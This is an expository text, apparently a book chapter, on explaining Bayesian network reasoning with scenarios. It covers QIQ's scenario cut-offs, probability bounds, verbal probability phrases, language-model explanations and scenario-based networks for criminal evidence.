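In a network too large for exact calculation, Poole's tree still gives limits. Suppose Harry has only sneezed, and the program has found the two leading stories, with joint probabilities of 0.0648 and 0.0662. One branch, "cold and cat", remains unopened, with a probability of 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008. At one extreme the branch contains no story with a cold that fits the evidence, and at the other all of it does. The probability of a cold must therefore lie between

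0.0648 / (0.0648 + 0.0662 + 0.008) = 0.466

and

(0.0648 + 0.008) / (0.0648 + 0.0662 + 0.008) = 0.524

The true value is 0.523. Opening more branches narrows the range.

We can't tell from a gap alone whether the program has missed one important story or many minor ones. We can tell if we use an exact search that lists stories from most to least probable, because no unlisted story can be more probable than the last one found. Local search doesn't guarantee this, so a large gap after one is a reason to keep looking.

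## Deciding how many scenarios to show

A program that lists stories in order of probability needs a rule for when to stop. Each additional story makes the explanation more complete but harder to read. The designer can calculate a limit on the error from stopping early, because the omitted stories can change the answer by no more than their combined probability.

Suppose the displayed stories in which the target holds have a combined posterior probability of A, and the displayed stories in which it fails have B. The remaining stories hold 1 − A − B. If the target fails in all of them, its probability is A. If it holds in all of them, its probability is A + (1 − A − B), which is 1 − B. Therefore

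A ≤ P(target | evidence) ≤ 1 − B

The width of this range is one minus the coverage. The argument requires only that the stories don't overlap and that each one specifies whether the target is true. It works for any selection of stories, although the most probable ones give the narrowest range, and for any event specified in all the stories. For Harry's sneeze, the two leading stories account for 94 percent of the probability, so the range is 6 percentage points wide for both a cold and a cat.

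These limits assume that the program knows the total probability of the evidence. If it doesn't, it can use the limits that Poole derived from the unopened branches of the search tree. When the stories found have a joint probability of S and the unopened branches have Q, the midpoint of the range is wrong by at most

Q / (2(S + Q))

For the sneeze, with Q = 0.008 and S = 0.131, that is 0.029.

### When the best pair points the wrong way

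In the first calculation for Harry's sneeze, the two leading stories have probabilities of 0.467 with a cold and 0.477 without, so showing only those two makes a cold seem slightly less likely than not. The remaining stories have a total probability of 0.056, which means the probability of a cold could be anywhere from 0.467 to 0.523. The true value is 0.523, because the only possible story without a cold is already shown and all the remaining stories include one.

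The program should therefore report the remainder for each side separately. If it printed a single line giving 0.056 for "other stories", the reader would not know which way to correct the comparison. QIQ does this correctly by printing its remainder of 0.06 under the stories with a cold.

A reader can rely on the comparison when the displayed stories on one side have more than half of the total probability, because the remaining stories cannot outweigh them. After the paw marks and the barking, the story without a cold meets this condition, with a probability of 0.552. After the sneeze alone, neither story reaches 0.5.

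The four-gate circuit, where current flows if A is defective or if B is defective together with C or D, is a more serious case. Poole and Provan (2013), in *What is an Optimal Diagnosis?*, give the posterior probability of every combination of faults. If the target is a defective C, the combinations divide like this:

| Defective gates | C defective | C working |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.340 | |
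| A | | 0.282 |
| B and D | | 0.214 |
| A and C | 0.050 | |
| All other combinations | 0.049 | 0.066 |
| Total | 0.44 | 0.56 |

C is more likely to be working than defective, even though it is defective in the most probable story. That story has a probability of 0.340, and the most probable story with a working C has a probability of 0.282. From these two stories alone, a reader can conclude only that the probability that C is defective is between 0.34 and 0.72. Adding the story in which B and D are defective and C works lowers the upper limit to 0.505. The limit falls below one half only with a third story in which C works, which has a probability of 0.031.

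Many weak stories together can outweigh a strong one by a much larger margin. Suppose a production line stops if its power supply fails, with probability 0.01, or if any of 40 sensors fails, each with probability 0.001. The failures are independent, and the line has stopped. The story in which only the power supply failed has a posterior probability of 0.197. Each story in which a single sensor failed has 0.0195, so the best pair favours the power supply by ten to one. But the 40 single-sensor stories together hold 0.780, and the posterior probability that the power supply failed is only 0.205, so the odds are almost four to one against it. The best pair shows only that this probability lies between 0.197 and 0.98, a range too wide to support a conclusion.

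This is the overspecification problem again, and merging the stories solves it for some readers. The merged story, "exactly one sensor failed", has a probability of 0.780, and together with the power-supply story it leaves only 0.023 of the probability unaccounted for. A technician who has to find the faulty sensor still needs the 40 separate stories, and no short list will cover them.

### The cut-offs in QIQ

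Henrion and Druzdzel describe two cut-offs for the stories on each side. The program lists a story if it accounts for more than 10 percent of its side's total probability. It groups the rest as "other less probable scenario(s)", which together should account for less than 15 percent of that total. Because the cut-offs are relative to each side, the reader sees the most probable stories for a conclusion even when the conclusion is improbable.

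After the sneeze, the story with a cold, a cat and an allergy accounts for 8.7 percent of the probability of a cold, so QIQ leaves it in the group. After the paw marks and the barking, its share rises to 11.8 percent, and QIQ lists it. The 15 percent rule alone would not have required listing it, because the two minor stories with a cold together account for only 14.5 percent of that probability.

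The two rules can conflict. The first keeps the list short, since at most nine stories can each make up more than 10 percent of a side, but the remainder can be any size. The second limits only the remainder, so the list can be any length. On the stopped production line, each single-sensor story makes up about 2.5 percent of its side, so the first rule would exclude them all and the second would require listing 35. Henrion and Druzdzel do not say which rule should take priority. A short list with a large remainder printed under it seems better than 35 nearly identical stories, provided the reader notices the remainder.

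When both sides satisfy the 15 percent rule, the range for the target is less than 0.15 wide. A reader who ignores the remainders and rescales the listed stories' probabilities to add up to 1 will be wrong by at most about four percentage points. That error could make the wrong side look more probable only if the true posterior is between 0.46 and 0.54, as it is for Harry's sneeze (0.523).

*A comfort measure for diagnostic problem solving* (Peng and Reggia, 1989) proposes a single cut-off for the whole list. The user chooses a probability, the "comfort measure", and the program returns the smallest set of hypotheses whose posteriors add up to more than that. For Harry's sneeze, 0.9 requires two stories and 0.95 requires three. This suits a doctor who wants a list that probably contains the right diagnosis. It is less suitable for explaining a particular conclusion, because if the conclusion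 has a probability of 0.04, a list that reaches 0.95 may contain no story in which it is true.

All these cut-offs use shares of the posterior. A fixed cut-off on joint probability would not work, because each additional finding lowers every story's joint probability or leaves it unchanged. In tests of their TopEpsilon search, Huang and Henrion had to lower the threshold in steps from 10⁻² to 10⁻²⁰ and had no simple way to choose the right value in advance.

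Users can also change the 15 percent limit in QIQ to get a longer or shorter explanation. Lacave and Díez point out that adjustable thresholds let a program offer different levels of detail without a model of what each user knows.

### How concentrated the probability is in large networks

A short list can satisfy these rules only if a few stories hold most of the probability, which becomes harder as stories get longer. If a story must specify n independent events, each of which takes its likelier value with probability 0.9, the most probable story has probability 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.12 for 20 events and 0.005 for 50. With 20 events, it takes about 1,250 stories to cover 85 percent of the probability. A search program could easily handle that many, since they are only about a tenth of one percent of the 1,048,576 possible stories, but they are too many for a person to read. Events irrelevant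 to the target do not cause this problem, because the program can sum them out.

Druzdzel (2013), in *Some Properties of Joint Probability Distributions*, explains why probability should still be concentrated in many networks. The probability of a complete story is a product with one factor for each variable, so its logarithm is a sum. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities roughly follows a bell curve. The stories' probabilities then differ by orders of magnitude, and a small fraction of the stories can account for most of the total probability.

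That fraction is smaller when the probability tables are more lopsided. With ten independent yes-or-no variables, each split 0.9 to 0.1, the 11 most probable of the 1,024 combinations hold 74 percent of the probability. With a split of 0.7 to 0.3, they hold 15 percent. Druzdzel argues that tables become more lopsided as people learn more about a subject, so a few stories should dominate most clearly when the subject is well understood.

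Druzdzel checked this on parts of ALARM, a network for monitoring patients under anaesthesia. One part had 13 variables and 525,312 possible states. The most probable state had a probability of 0.52, and the top 11 together had 0.75. Another 48 brought the total to 0.91. (Druzdzel says 49 states are needed to reach 0.91, but 11 and 48 add up to 59.) These figures describe the network before anyone enters evidence. An unusual finding could rule out the dominant state and spread the probability over many rare ones.

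Bidyuk, Dechter and Rollon measured concentration after entering evidence. Bidyuk, Dechter and Rollon (2014), in *Active Tuples-based Scheme for Bounding Posterior Beliefs*, used partial assignments that give values only to a *cutset*, a set of variables that removes the loops from the network once their values are fixed. They reported how much of the probability of the evidence these assignments held, which is the same as their share of the posterior. These are the results for six of their eight networks:

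| Network | Variables | Assignments examined | Share of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 37 | 25 | 86% |
| cpcs360b (medicine) | 360 | 282 | 92% |
| Munin3 (nerve and muscle tests) | 1,044 | 4,312 | 83% |
| Barley (growing malting barley) | 48 | 12,478 | 52% |
| Munin4 (nerve and muscle tests) | 1,041 | 5,194 | 24% |
| cpcs422b (medicine) | 422 | 4,598 | 12% |

The number of variables is a poor guide to concentration. Barley is one of the smallest networks, but some of its variables have dozens of possible values, up to 67. The results for Munin4 and cpcs422b are also evidence against Huang and Henrion's claim in the TopEpsilon paper that concentration is a virtually universal property of diagnostic networks because most faults and diseases are rare.

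The experiment may understate how concentrated the probability is in real cases. Bidyuk and colleagues chose the evidence at random in every network except Barley, so it may have been stranger than a real patient's findings. They also found the assignments by sampling, which can miss some of the most probable ones. However, a complete story can never be more probable than the partial assignment it extends. Henrion and Druzdzel's impression that two to four scenarios often hold most of the probability could still be right, because a scenario needs only the variables that matter to one target. But the figures are a good reason to check the coverage in each case.

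An estimate can be good even when coverage is low. Henrion tested the TopN program on 12 medical cases, in which it examined between 277 and 30,000 combinations of diseases. The guaranteed ranges were often wide, with a median width of 0.21 and a maximum of 1.0, which is useless. Yet when the program rescaled the probabilities of the combinations it had examined, the typical error of its estimates averaged about 1 percentage point and was about 6 in the worst case. The guarantee has to allow for all the unexamined combinations falling on one side, but in these cases they seem to have resembled the examined ones.

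Henrion warned that this assumption may not always hold. All 12 cases were also simple enough for an exact algorithm to solve, because the estimates had to be checked against exact answers. The assumption is riskier for a reader with two or three stories than for a program with thousands. It fails in Harry's case, where all the missing probability is on one side.

### Listing stories by what is at stake

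Henrion and Druzdzel suggested that a program used for decisions could rank scenarios by expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. They had not yet made this improvement to QIQ. In medicine, for example, an unlikely scenario that ends in death may deserve to rank above a more likely one with minor consequences.

Suppose a patient has chest pain, and the doctor asks why the program thinks a strained muscle is the likely cause. The losses in this example are what it would cost to miss each condition, on an arbitrary scale:

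| Cause | Posterior | Loss if missed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strained muscle | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Acid reflux | 0.28 | 2 | 0.56 |
| Heart attack | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 |

The heart attack accounts for less than 7 percent of the probability that the cause is something other than a strained muscle, so the 10 percent rule would hide it, even though it has by far the largest expected loss. Omitting stories with a small combined probability can therefore be acceptable when explaining a probability but not when making a decision. If the omitted stories have a combined probability of r and the worst possible loss is L, the reader could be missing an expected loss of up to r × L.

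Stakes also affect how many stories a decision requires. In one of Poole and Provan's examples, replacing a defective gate gains a dollar and replacing a working one loses a dollar, so a gate is worth replacing only if it is more likely than not to be defective. As the circuit showed, it takes three stories with a working C to establish that C should stay. In another example, leaving a defective gate in place costs ten dollars, so replacement pays whenever the probability of a defect is above 1/12, or about 0.083. The story in which B and C are defective has a probability of 0.340, so it alone justifies replacing C. More generally, a program given the threshold for acting can stop adding stories once the whole range from A to 1 − B lies on one side of it.

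Somebody has to supply the utilities, which may differ between users. Poole and Provan accept that their view allows no value-free definition of a diagnosis. They also argue that there is no point in distinguishing diagnoses when doing so would not change the decision. By that reasoning, there is less reason to list a story in which the patient dies whatever the doctor does than one in which treatment would help.

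A list ranked entirely by stakes would explain the probability poorly, because a few alarming stories could fill the screen while accounting for very little of the probability. Readers might also assume that a story is likely because it is at the top. It would be safer to choose the main list by probability and add the dangerous stories under a separate heading, each with its probability.

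## Comparing scenarios and putting the comparison into words

From a list of stories and their probabilities, a reader can see which story is more probable but not why. QIQ therefore also compares the stories. The user types "why cold", and the program fills in templates to print a short text with five parts. Henrion and Druzdzel published two of these texts, paraphrased here:

| Part | After the sneeze | After the sneeze, paw marks and barking |
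|---|---|---|
| What is known | A cold or an allergy must have caused the sneezing | The same, and a dog must have caused the barking; a cat, a dog or something unknown could have caused the paw marks |
| Stories with a cold | Cold, no cat, hence no allergy: 0.47. Others: 0.06 | Cold, no cat, hence no allergy, dog: 0.38. Cold, cat causing allergy, dog: 0.05. Others: 0.01 |
| Stories without a cold | No cold, cat causing allergy: 0.48 | No cold, cat causing allergy, dog: 0.56 |
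| Comparison | The first two stories are about equally likely | The first story with a cold is much more likely than the second, but somewhat less likely than the story without a cold |
| Conclusion | A cold is "slightly more likely than not" (0.52) | A cold is "fairly unlikely" (0.44) |

Most of the comparison is between the leading story with a cold, called the cold story below, and the story without one, called the cat story. QIQ presents reasons as *contrasts*, which are differences between two stories in the probability of one component event. It lists the contrasts that favour the more probable story after "because" and those that favour the other after "although". By default, it mentions a contrast only if the two probabilities differ by a factor of more than 1.2.

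After the sneeze, the cat story is very slightly more probable than the cold story. "Because" therefore introduces the low probability of a cold compared with no cold (0.08 against 0.92), and "although" introduces the high probability of no cat compared with a cat (0.9 against 0.1).

The last line begins with "Therefore", but in the first text its conclusion follows only if the reader adds the 0.06 for the other stories. A line with the total probability of a cold, like the one in the second text, would have made the first text clearer.

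### Turning a list of events into a story

QIQ puts each event after its causes and joins them with a few connecting words. "Causing" links a cause to an effect when both occur, as in "cat causing allergy". The designer has to record which arrows stand for causes so that QIQ can choose this word. The probability tables are not enough, because reversing any arrow with Bayes' rule gives a network with the same joint probabilities.

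In the printed stories, "hence" introduces something that must follow. "No cat, hence no allergy" is correct because nothing except a cat gives Harry an allergy attack. "No cat, hence no paw marks" would be wrong because a dog or an unknown cause could have left paw marks.

"But" introduces an event that is improbable given what came before it, as in "cat, but no allergy", which has a probability of 0.2. Henrion and Druzdzel do not say how improbable an event must be. Neither text contains a "but", because the only story that needs one, with a cold and a cat but no allergy, is too improbable to appear on the list.

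These words can overstate what the network supports. In one of Henrion and Druzdzel's examples of a well-told story, the dog causes both the barking and the paw marks. The dog certainly caused the barking. But if there is a dog and no cat, paw marks have a probability of 0.55, and the dog itself produces them with a probability of only 0.5. If there are paw marks, the probability that the dog left them is therefore 0.5 / 0.55, or 0.91. Otherwise they come from the unknown causes alone. The printed text is less specific. It adds "dog" to the story without saying what the dog did, and lists the possible causes of the marks separately.

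### Why a few contrasts can explain a comparison

Contrasts work because the probability of a story is a product. The probability of the evidence is the same for any two stories, so it cancels when one takes the ratio of their posteriors. For stories A and B,

P(A | evidence) / P(B | evidence) = ∏ P(xᵢ in A | its parents in A) / P(xᵢ in B | its parents in B)

The ratio of the two stories' probabilities is thus the product of the ratios of their component probabilities. An event that is equally probable in both stories contributes a factor of 1, so the program can leave it out, which can make the comparison short even when the stories are long. Henrion and Druzdzel also thought that people find it easier to compare two stories by their differences than to judge how probable each one is alone.

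For Harry, the full set of factors is:

| Event | Cold story | Cat story | Ratio | Printed by QIQ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold or no cold | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.087 | Yes |
| No cat or cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | Yes |
| No allergy or allergy | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | No |
| Sneezing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | No |
| Product after the sneeze | 0.0648 | 0.0662 | 0.98 | |
| Paw marks, given a dog | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.71 | No |
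| Product after all the evidence | | | 0.69 | |

The dog and its barking have the same probabilities in both stories, so they do not affect the ratio.

### What QIQ's contrasts leave out

The two contrasts that QIQ prints after the sneeze multiply to 0.087 × 9 = 0.78, but the ratio of the stories' probabilities is 0.98. The missing factor is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Without a cat, Harry is certain not to have an allergy attack, while a cat sets one off only 80 percent of the time. This factor counts against the cat story and is large enough to print under QIQ's rule.

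A reader who multiplied the printed figures would conclude that the cold story is about a fifth less probable than the cat story, when the two are almost equally probable. Even without multiplying, a reader could think that the cat story requires only a cat. If a cat set off an attack only 40 percent of the time, the cold story would be almost twice as probable as the cat story, but the contrasts for cold and cat would be the same.

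The second text has a more serious gap. The comparison has changed from "about as likely" to "somewhat less likely", but the text gives the same two contrasts with the same figures, which can't explain the change. The change comes from the paw marks, which the stories now also have to account for. Their probability is 0.775 if there are two animals in the house and 0.55 if there is only a dog. Dividing 0.55 by 0.775 gives a factor of 0.71, which reduces the ratio from 0.98 to 0.69.

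The second text includes a dog in every story, so a reader might reasonably infer that the dog fully explains the paw marks and that the marks are no longer evidence of a cat. If that were true, the probability of a cold would return to 0.52, its value after the sneeze alone. It rises only to 0.45 (0.44 as printed) because the marks are still some evidence of a cat.

The two omitted ratios partly cancel (1.25 × 0.71 = 0.89), so the printed contrasts look more complete than they are. Henrion and Druzdzel do not explain the omissions. Both contrasts that QIQ prints concern variables without parents, so the program may have compared only those. Under the stated rule, the comparison would read roughly as follows. The cold story is somewhat less likely than the cat story because a cold is a great deal less likely than no cold (0.08/0.92) and a dog alone is less likely to leave paw marks than a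 dog and a cat together (0.55/0.775). This holds even though no cat is a great deal more likely than a cat (0.9/0.1) and a cat does not always set off an attack (1/0.8).

A program that follows the rule can still omit too much, because small factors multiply. Four contrasts of 1.19 each fall below the threshold, but if they all favour the same story, together they double its probability relative to the other. QIQ already prints a line for the stories it leaves out, and it could also print the product of the factors it leaves out.

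### Phrases for comparing two probabilities

QIQ prints a phrase such as "a great deal more likely" next to each pair of figures. It takes these phrases from an experiment described in *How Much More Probable is "Much More Probable"?* (Elsaesser and Henrion, 2013; first published in 1990). An earlier program of Elsaesser's chose phrases by ratio. According to Lacave and Díez, it used "a great deal more likely" when a probability had grown at least fivefold and "much more likely" for growth between two and a half and five times. The experiment was meant to test whether people use the phrases this way.

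Elsaesser and Henrion sent questionnaires to 25 technical staff at the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, and got 19 usable replies. Each question gave the probability of an abstract "Event A" before and after some new information, and respondents chose the phrase that best described the change. There were four phrases for increases and four for decreases. They judged 747 randomly chosen pairs of probabilities.

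If p₁ is the earlier probability and p₂ the later one, people might switch from one phrase to the next at a fixed ratio, a fixed difference or a fixed ratio of odds:

- p₂ = c × p₁
- p₂ = p₁ + c
- p₂ / (1 − p₂) = c × p₁ / (1 − p₁)

The fixed difference fitted best. For increases, people moved from "a little" to "somewhat" at about 9 percentage points, to "quite a bit" at about 18 and to "a great deal" at about 32. Decreases followed a similar pattern, except that the boundary for "a great deal less likely" depended on the starting point. It was a fall of about 33 points when starting from 50 percent and about 51 points when starting from 90 percent.

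The fitted boundaries agreed with the respondents' choices 72 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for picking at random among four phrases. Agreement would probably be somewhat lower for new readers, because Elsaesser and Henrion fitted the boundaries to the same answers they then counted. They also tested only probabilities from 1 to 99 percent, and warned that people may use different phrases for more extreme ones. They did not test whether people can read a phrase and work out what change it describes, as the reader of an explanation must.

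A deeper difficulty with scenarios is that people choose phrases by the difference between two probabilities, but comparing scenarios requires multiplying the ratios. One of the questions described a fall from 5 percent to 1 percent, which is "a little less likely" by the fitted boundaries, although the event has become one fifth as probable. Suppose one story includes an event with a probability of 0.01 where its rival has one with 0.05, and another event with a probability of 0.9 where its rival has one with 0.5. The phrases would be "a little less likely" and "a great deal more likely", so the first story would seem much more probable, but its probability is only 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36 times its rival's.

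The phrases for Harry's first comparison happen to work well. Both contrasts get "a great deal", one on each side, so a reader who ignores the numbers will judge the two sides even, which is closer to the truth than the 0.78 that comes from multiplying the numbers. After the paw marks and the barking, the same phrases will lead the reader to the same conclusion, but it will be wrong.

A designer would therefore do better to state the factor when describing contrasts, for example "about eleven times less likely". A phrase based on differences still suits the change in the target's own probability, which the respondents judged.

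### Phrases for a single probability

QIQ also has phrases for single probabilities. It describes events with adjectives, such as "unlikely", and causal links with adverbs of frequency. For example, a cat "commonly" causes an allergy (0.8), and a dog causes barking "as often as not" (0.5). The boundaries between phrases can look arbitrary. A cold at 0.08 and the unknown causes of paw marks at 0.1 are both "very unlikely", but a cat at 0.1 is "unlikely".

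Readers agree fairly well on the order of such phrases but less well on the probabilities they stand for. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several studies in a table that gives "highly probable" an average of 0.90, "probable" 0.68 and "not probable" 0.18. In one of those studies, however, the middle half of the answers for "likely" ran from 0.55 to 0.85, so a quarter of the respondents put it at 0.55 or lower. Some of the averages are odd, such as 0.60 for "quite probable", which is lower than the average for "probable".

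The meaning of a probability phrase also varies with context and language. Henrion and Druzdzel note that a nuclear safety engineer and a physician mean quite different things by "uncommon", and that "unlikely" may mean different probabilities for an allergy to an antibiotic and for death during an operation. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) asked speakers of five languages to draw the proportions that various phrases suggested to them. French, German, Mandarin and Arabic speakers drew lower proportions than English speakers for their equivalents of "likely" and "probable", in some cases below 50 percent. Only five expressions, including "almost certain" and "chances about even", showed no significant difference between languages. A designer translating QIQ's templates would therefore need new probability boundaries for most of the phrases.

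QIQ handles this variation by letting users choose among several sets of phrases or supply their own, and a network can use different sets for different events. It also prints the number beside each phrase.

Readers need the number in the last line of the second text, which calls a cold with a probability of 0.44 "fairly unlikely". Most readers would take that phrase to mean something well below 0.44, since even "not very probable" averages 0.20 in the combined table. QIQ's list of phrases includes "less likely than not", which would have fitted. The program had called a cold "slightly more likely than not" after the sneeze alone, so the new phrase makes a fall of eight percentage points seem much larger than it is. By Elsaesser and Henrion's boundaries, that fall makes a cold only "a little less likely". The phrase also obscures how much the evidence as a whole has raised the probability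 of a cold, which was 0.08 before Harry sneezed.

Elsaesser and Henrion recommended that any real system should be able to show the numbers behind its phrases. The best evidence for doing so comes from a study that David Budescu and colleagues published in 2014. More than 10,000 people in 24 countries read statements from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They took the panel's probability phrases to mean values closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. When the text gave a numerical range next to each phrase, their interpretations were closer to the intended ones and they distinguished better between phrases. The study concerned single statements, so it doesn't show whether numbers help people weigh one contrast against another.

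### Letting a language model write the text

Templates produce stiff and repetitive prose. *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) tests a more recent example, a system that prints that one event is evidence that another "becomes strongly more likely". A large language model can write more naturally and answer follow-up questions, but it may get the probabilities wrong.

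*QUITE* (2024) gave language models descriptions of belief networks in ordinary language, some expressing probabilities as numbers and others as phrases. All the models failed on questions that required reasoning from effects to causes or explaining away, even when they could write out their steps. Training a model to translate the problem into a probabilistic programming language and letting a program do the calculation worked much better.

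By 2026 a leading model could usually do the calculation itself, but its failures were hard to notice. In *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios*, Keppens (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to explain likelihood ratios from four small networks about criminal evidence. A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a finding if a suspect is guilty divided by its probability if the suspect is innocent. Keppens repeated the request 100 times for each network and compared the answers with the exact values.

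One network of 14 variables represented a case in which investigators had already found a trace on the suspect that matched the victim. The question was how strongly a second trace, found on the victim and matching the suspect, would point to guilt. The correct ratio was about 18. In nearly half the runs the model answered about 390, more than 20 times too high, which is the value one gets by ignoring the first trace. One typical answer added a fluent but false explanation that the first trace made no difference once one knew whether the suspect was guilty. In fact, the first trace makes it more likely that even an innocent suspect had contact with the victim, which makes the second trace less surprising.

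Another network models a juror who learns, after a verdict of not guilty, that the defendant has previous convictions. The correct ratio is 0.66, which slightly favours innocence, but four of the 100 runs gave 1.21, which favours guilt.

When Keppens supplied the exact probabilities and told the model not to recalculate them, every ratio was correct. The answers also became shorter, but they still averaged 646 words for the network with the two traces, compared with about 160 for QIQ's longer text.

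The model's explanations could contain correct numbers without giving a useful reason. For the juror's network, the typical explanation was that previous convictions were less probable if the defendant was guilty (0.11) than if innocent (0.17), which only restates the ratio. The real reason is explaining away, which applies here because something must have led to the charge. If the defendant is guilty, hard evidence probably did, but if the defendant is innocent, previous convictions are a more likely explanation. The model often gave this reason once Keppens also supplied the messages that pass between variables in belief propagation, which show how each part of the network affects its neighbours. Keppens does not report how often, and judged the explanations by reading them rather than by scoring a sample.

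QIQ's second text has the same weakness for a similar reason. Templates and language models cannot be relied on to explain an influence that is missing from their input. For a scenario comparison, a suitable input would be the complete table of factors, including those for the evidence.

Supplying calculated results is now a common design. *Extending Bayesian Networks with Large Language Models for Interactive Semantic Explanations* (2025) describes a prototype for diagnosing dementia that gives a language model the output of an older explanation algorithm and notes on what the variables mean. Ágota (2024), in *BLIA*, presents what appears to be the same system and reports scores of 91 percent for faithfulness and 100 percent for handling uncertainty, but doesn't explain how the scores were assigned. The sample answer opens by calling the likelihood of Huntington's disease "high" without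 giving a number. A doctor might call 5 percent high for such a rare disease, so the reader can't tell what the network calculated.

Language models also add material of their own. Twitchell, Katsirelos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Complex ML Models to Domain Experts Using LLM & Visualization*, had ChatGPT-4 describe results from a network about breadmaking. It could explain a statistical test correctly but was inconsistent when interpreting what the variables meant to a baker. Its answers also depended heavily on how the program described the graph in words and on whether the variables had French or English names. The participants, three modellers and one bread expert, mostly found the answers too long.

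### Checking the text against the network

A program can check some of this. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) proposes three tests for texts that explain credit-risk scores. Every factor the text names must be in the list supplied to the language model, the text must give the right direction for each one, and it should name the most important factor. The paper also points out that a model set to give the same answer every time can still be wrong, and it reports a failure in the worked example distributed with its own software.

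These tests carry over easily to scenarios. The program would check that each contrast in the text comes from the table of factors and favours the story the text says it favours, and that the text includes the largest contrast. QIQ's two texts would pass all three tests despite their omissions. A fourth test would catch the omissions by multiplying the contrasts that the text mentions and comparing the product with the actual ratio of the stories' probabilities. For the sneeze, the product would be 0.78 and the actual ratio 0.98. After all the evidence, the product would be 0.78 and the actual ratio 0.69.

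The phrases also need checking, because language models and people attach different probabilities to them, as *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* reports. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) sets out a way to measure this by asking a model to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven phrases, from "impossible" to "certain". It also tests whether the model is consistent when converting numbers back to phrases. A designer can avoid the problem by choosing each phrase from a fixed table, as QIQ does, and having the language model copy the phrase with its number. A text search can then confirm that the output contains both.

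## Applying the method to evidence in a criminal trial

In a criminal trial, the competing stories exist before anyone builds a belief network, because the prosecution offers one and the defence another. A judge or jury must weigh both against evidence that may include statistics, such as the strength of a DNA match. Between 2014 and 2016, Vlek and colleagues developed a method for representing such stories in a belief network and then extracting them, with a report on how the evidence bears on each.

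Vlek and colleagues hold stories to a stricter standard than QIQ does. Henrion and Druzdzel count any consistent assignment of values as a scenario, including one in which Jane has no knife and does not stab Mark, but Mark dies anyway. Vlek and colleagues want the events to form a coherent story, because experiments such as Pennington and Hastie's suggest that jurors think in stories.

### From a scheme to a network

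A *scenario scheme* is the outline of a familiar kind of story, with blanks for the people. In the scheme for a fatal fight, X and Y have a fight, X has a knife, X stabs Y, and Y dies. The modeller fills in the names and makes each event a yes-or-no variable. Each arrow between events is labelled "c" if the first event causes the second and "t" if the first only comes earlier.

A modeller can *unfold* an event into a smaller story that gives more detail. This is worth doing if there is evidence about the details or investigators might find some. In *Constructing and Understanding Bayesian Networks for Legal Evidence with Scenario Schemes* (2015), Vlek, Prakken and colleagues applied this rule to a Dutch murder. The evidence included a knife and cuts to the victim's throat, so they unfolded the killing into a failed strangulation followed by a cut throat. They left the rival story, about an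 asylum seeker, in outline because DNA had already cleared the asylum seekers whom the police first suspected.

The modeller then adds a node for each piece of evidence, with an arrow from the event that it supports.

### What the scenario node does

Each story also has a *scenario node*, a yes-or-no variable for the story as a whole, with an arrow to every event in it. If the scenario node is true, every event is true with probability 1. If it is false, each event can still happen, and the modeller has to say how probable that is. For an event V with no other parents, the modeller first decides how probable V is before any evidence and then calculates

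P(V | scenario false) = (P(V) − P(scenario)) / (1 − P(scenario))

If a killing has a prior of 0.01 and the scenario has a prior of 0.001, the result is 0.009. This keeps each event's prior at the value the modeller wanted.

It also makes the events depend on one another. Nobody observes the scenario node directly, so evidence for one event makes the whole story more probable, which makes its other events more probable too. Vlek and colleagues call this the *transfer of evidential support*. To see how strong it is, take two events A and B with priors a and b and no arrow between them, and let s be the prior of the scenario node. Once someone proves A,

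P(B | A) = b + s(1 − a)(1 − b) / (a(1 − s))

If both events have a prior of 0.01 and s is 0.001, proving A raises the probability of B from 0.01 to 0.11. If s is 0.005, the probability of B rises to 0.50.

Some transfer of support between events is reasonable. People who come home to a broken window suspect that things are missing, because burglaries often involve both. But the strength of the transfer should depend on how often the events occur together. In their case study, Vlek and colleagues set every scenario node to 0.001 because they had no further information, so the strength comes from a default value. In a trial, proving an uncontested event, such as that the defendant knew the killer, could then support a contested event for which there is no evidence. Using a scenario node may also mean that some connections are counted twice, since the arrows between events already represent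 links such as a stabbing causing a death.

The scenario node can also be false when every event in the story is true. Suppose events A and B each have a prior of 0.1 and the scenario node has a prior of 0.001. The probability that both events happen is 0.0108, so even conclusive proof of both raises the scenario node's probability only to 0.001 / 0.0108, about 0.09. A judge would read that the story is improbable even though everything in it happened. A modeller can avoid this by defining the scenario as the *conjunction* of its events, which is true exactly when all of them are.

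### Joining the stories and getting them out again

To put rival stories in one network, the modeller draws an arrow from each scenario node to a *constraint node* and enters as evidence that at most one of the stories is true. If three stories each have a prior of 0.001, this hardly changes their probabilities, because two of them would almost never have been true together. Vlek and colleagues allow for all the stories being false. If the constraint ruled that out, the probability of each of the three would jump to one third before anyone had considered the evidence from the case.

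A program can turn such a network back into text. It starts with the events that have no parents within the story and follows the arrows, writing "therefore" for a causal link and "then" for a temporal one. For Jane and Mark, the text begins with the fight and the knife and continues with "Then Jane stabbed Mark. Therefore, Mark died." An unfolded event appears as one line that the reader can expand.

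The text is less exact than the graph. The program groups events by their distance from a shared cause or effect, so different graphs can produce the same text. It also joins two causes with "or" if one explains the other away, as in "Jane had a knife or a knife was lying nearby". But when the scenario node is true, every event in the story is true, so the network's story contains both knives.

In *Extracting scenarios from a Bayesian network as explanations for legal evidence*, Vlek, Prakken and colleagues described an earlier version that did not need scenario nodes. It started from the most probable values of the variables that matter for the charge and built a story around them, with slots for initial circumstances, goals, actions and consequences. The program put the evidence in the last slot and worked backwards, filling each earlier slot with the events that had the most explanatory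 power for the next one.

In one example, someone has broken a window, the fingermarks match X, and the stolen goods are at Y's home. The most probable values show only that X broke the window and stole the goods. The program adds that X had no money, that X and Y are friends, and that Y stole too, which accounts for the goods at Y's home. The only goal in the finished story is X's wish to steal. The scheme requires only one goal, so the story includes no reason for Y's theft.

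The program can also pick improbable events because it ranks by explanatory power alone. The later method avoids this search because the stories are already in the network, but it works only for networks built to include them.

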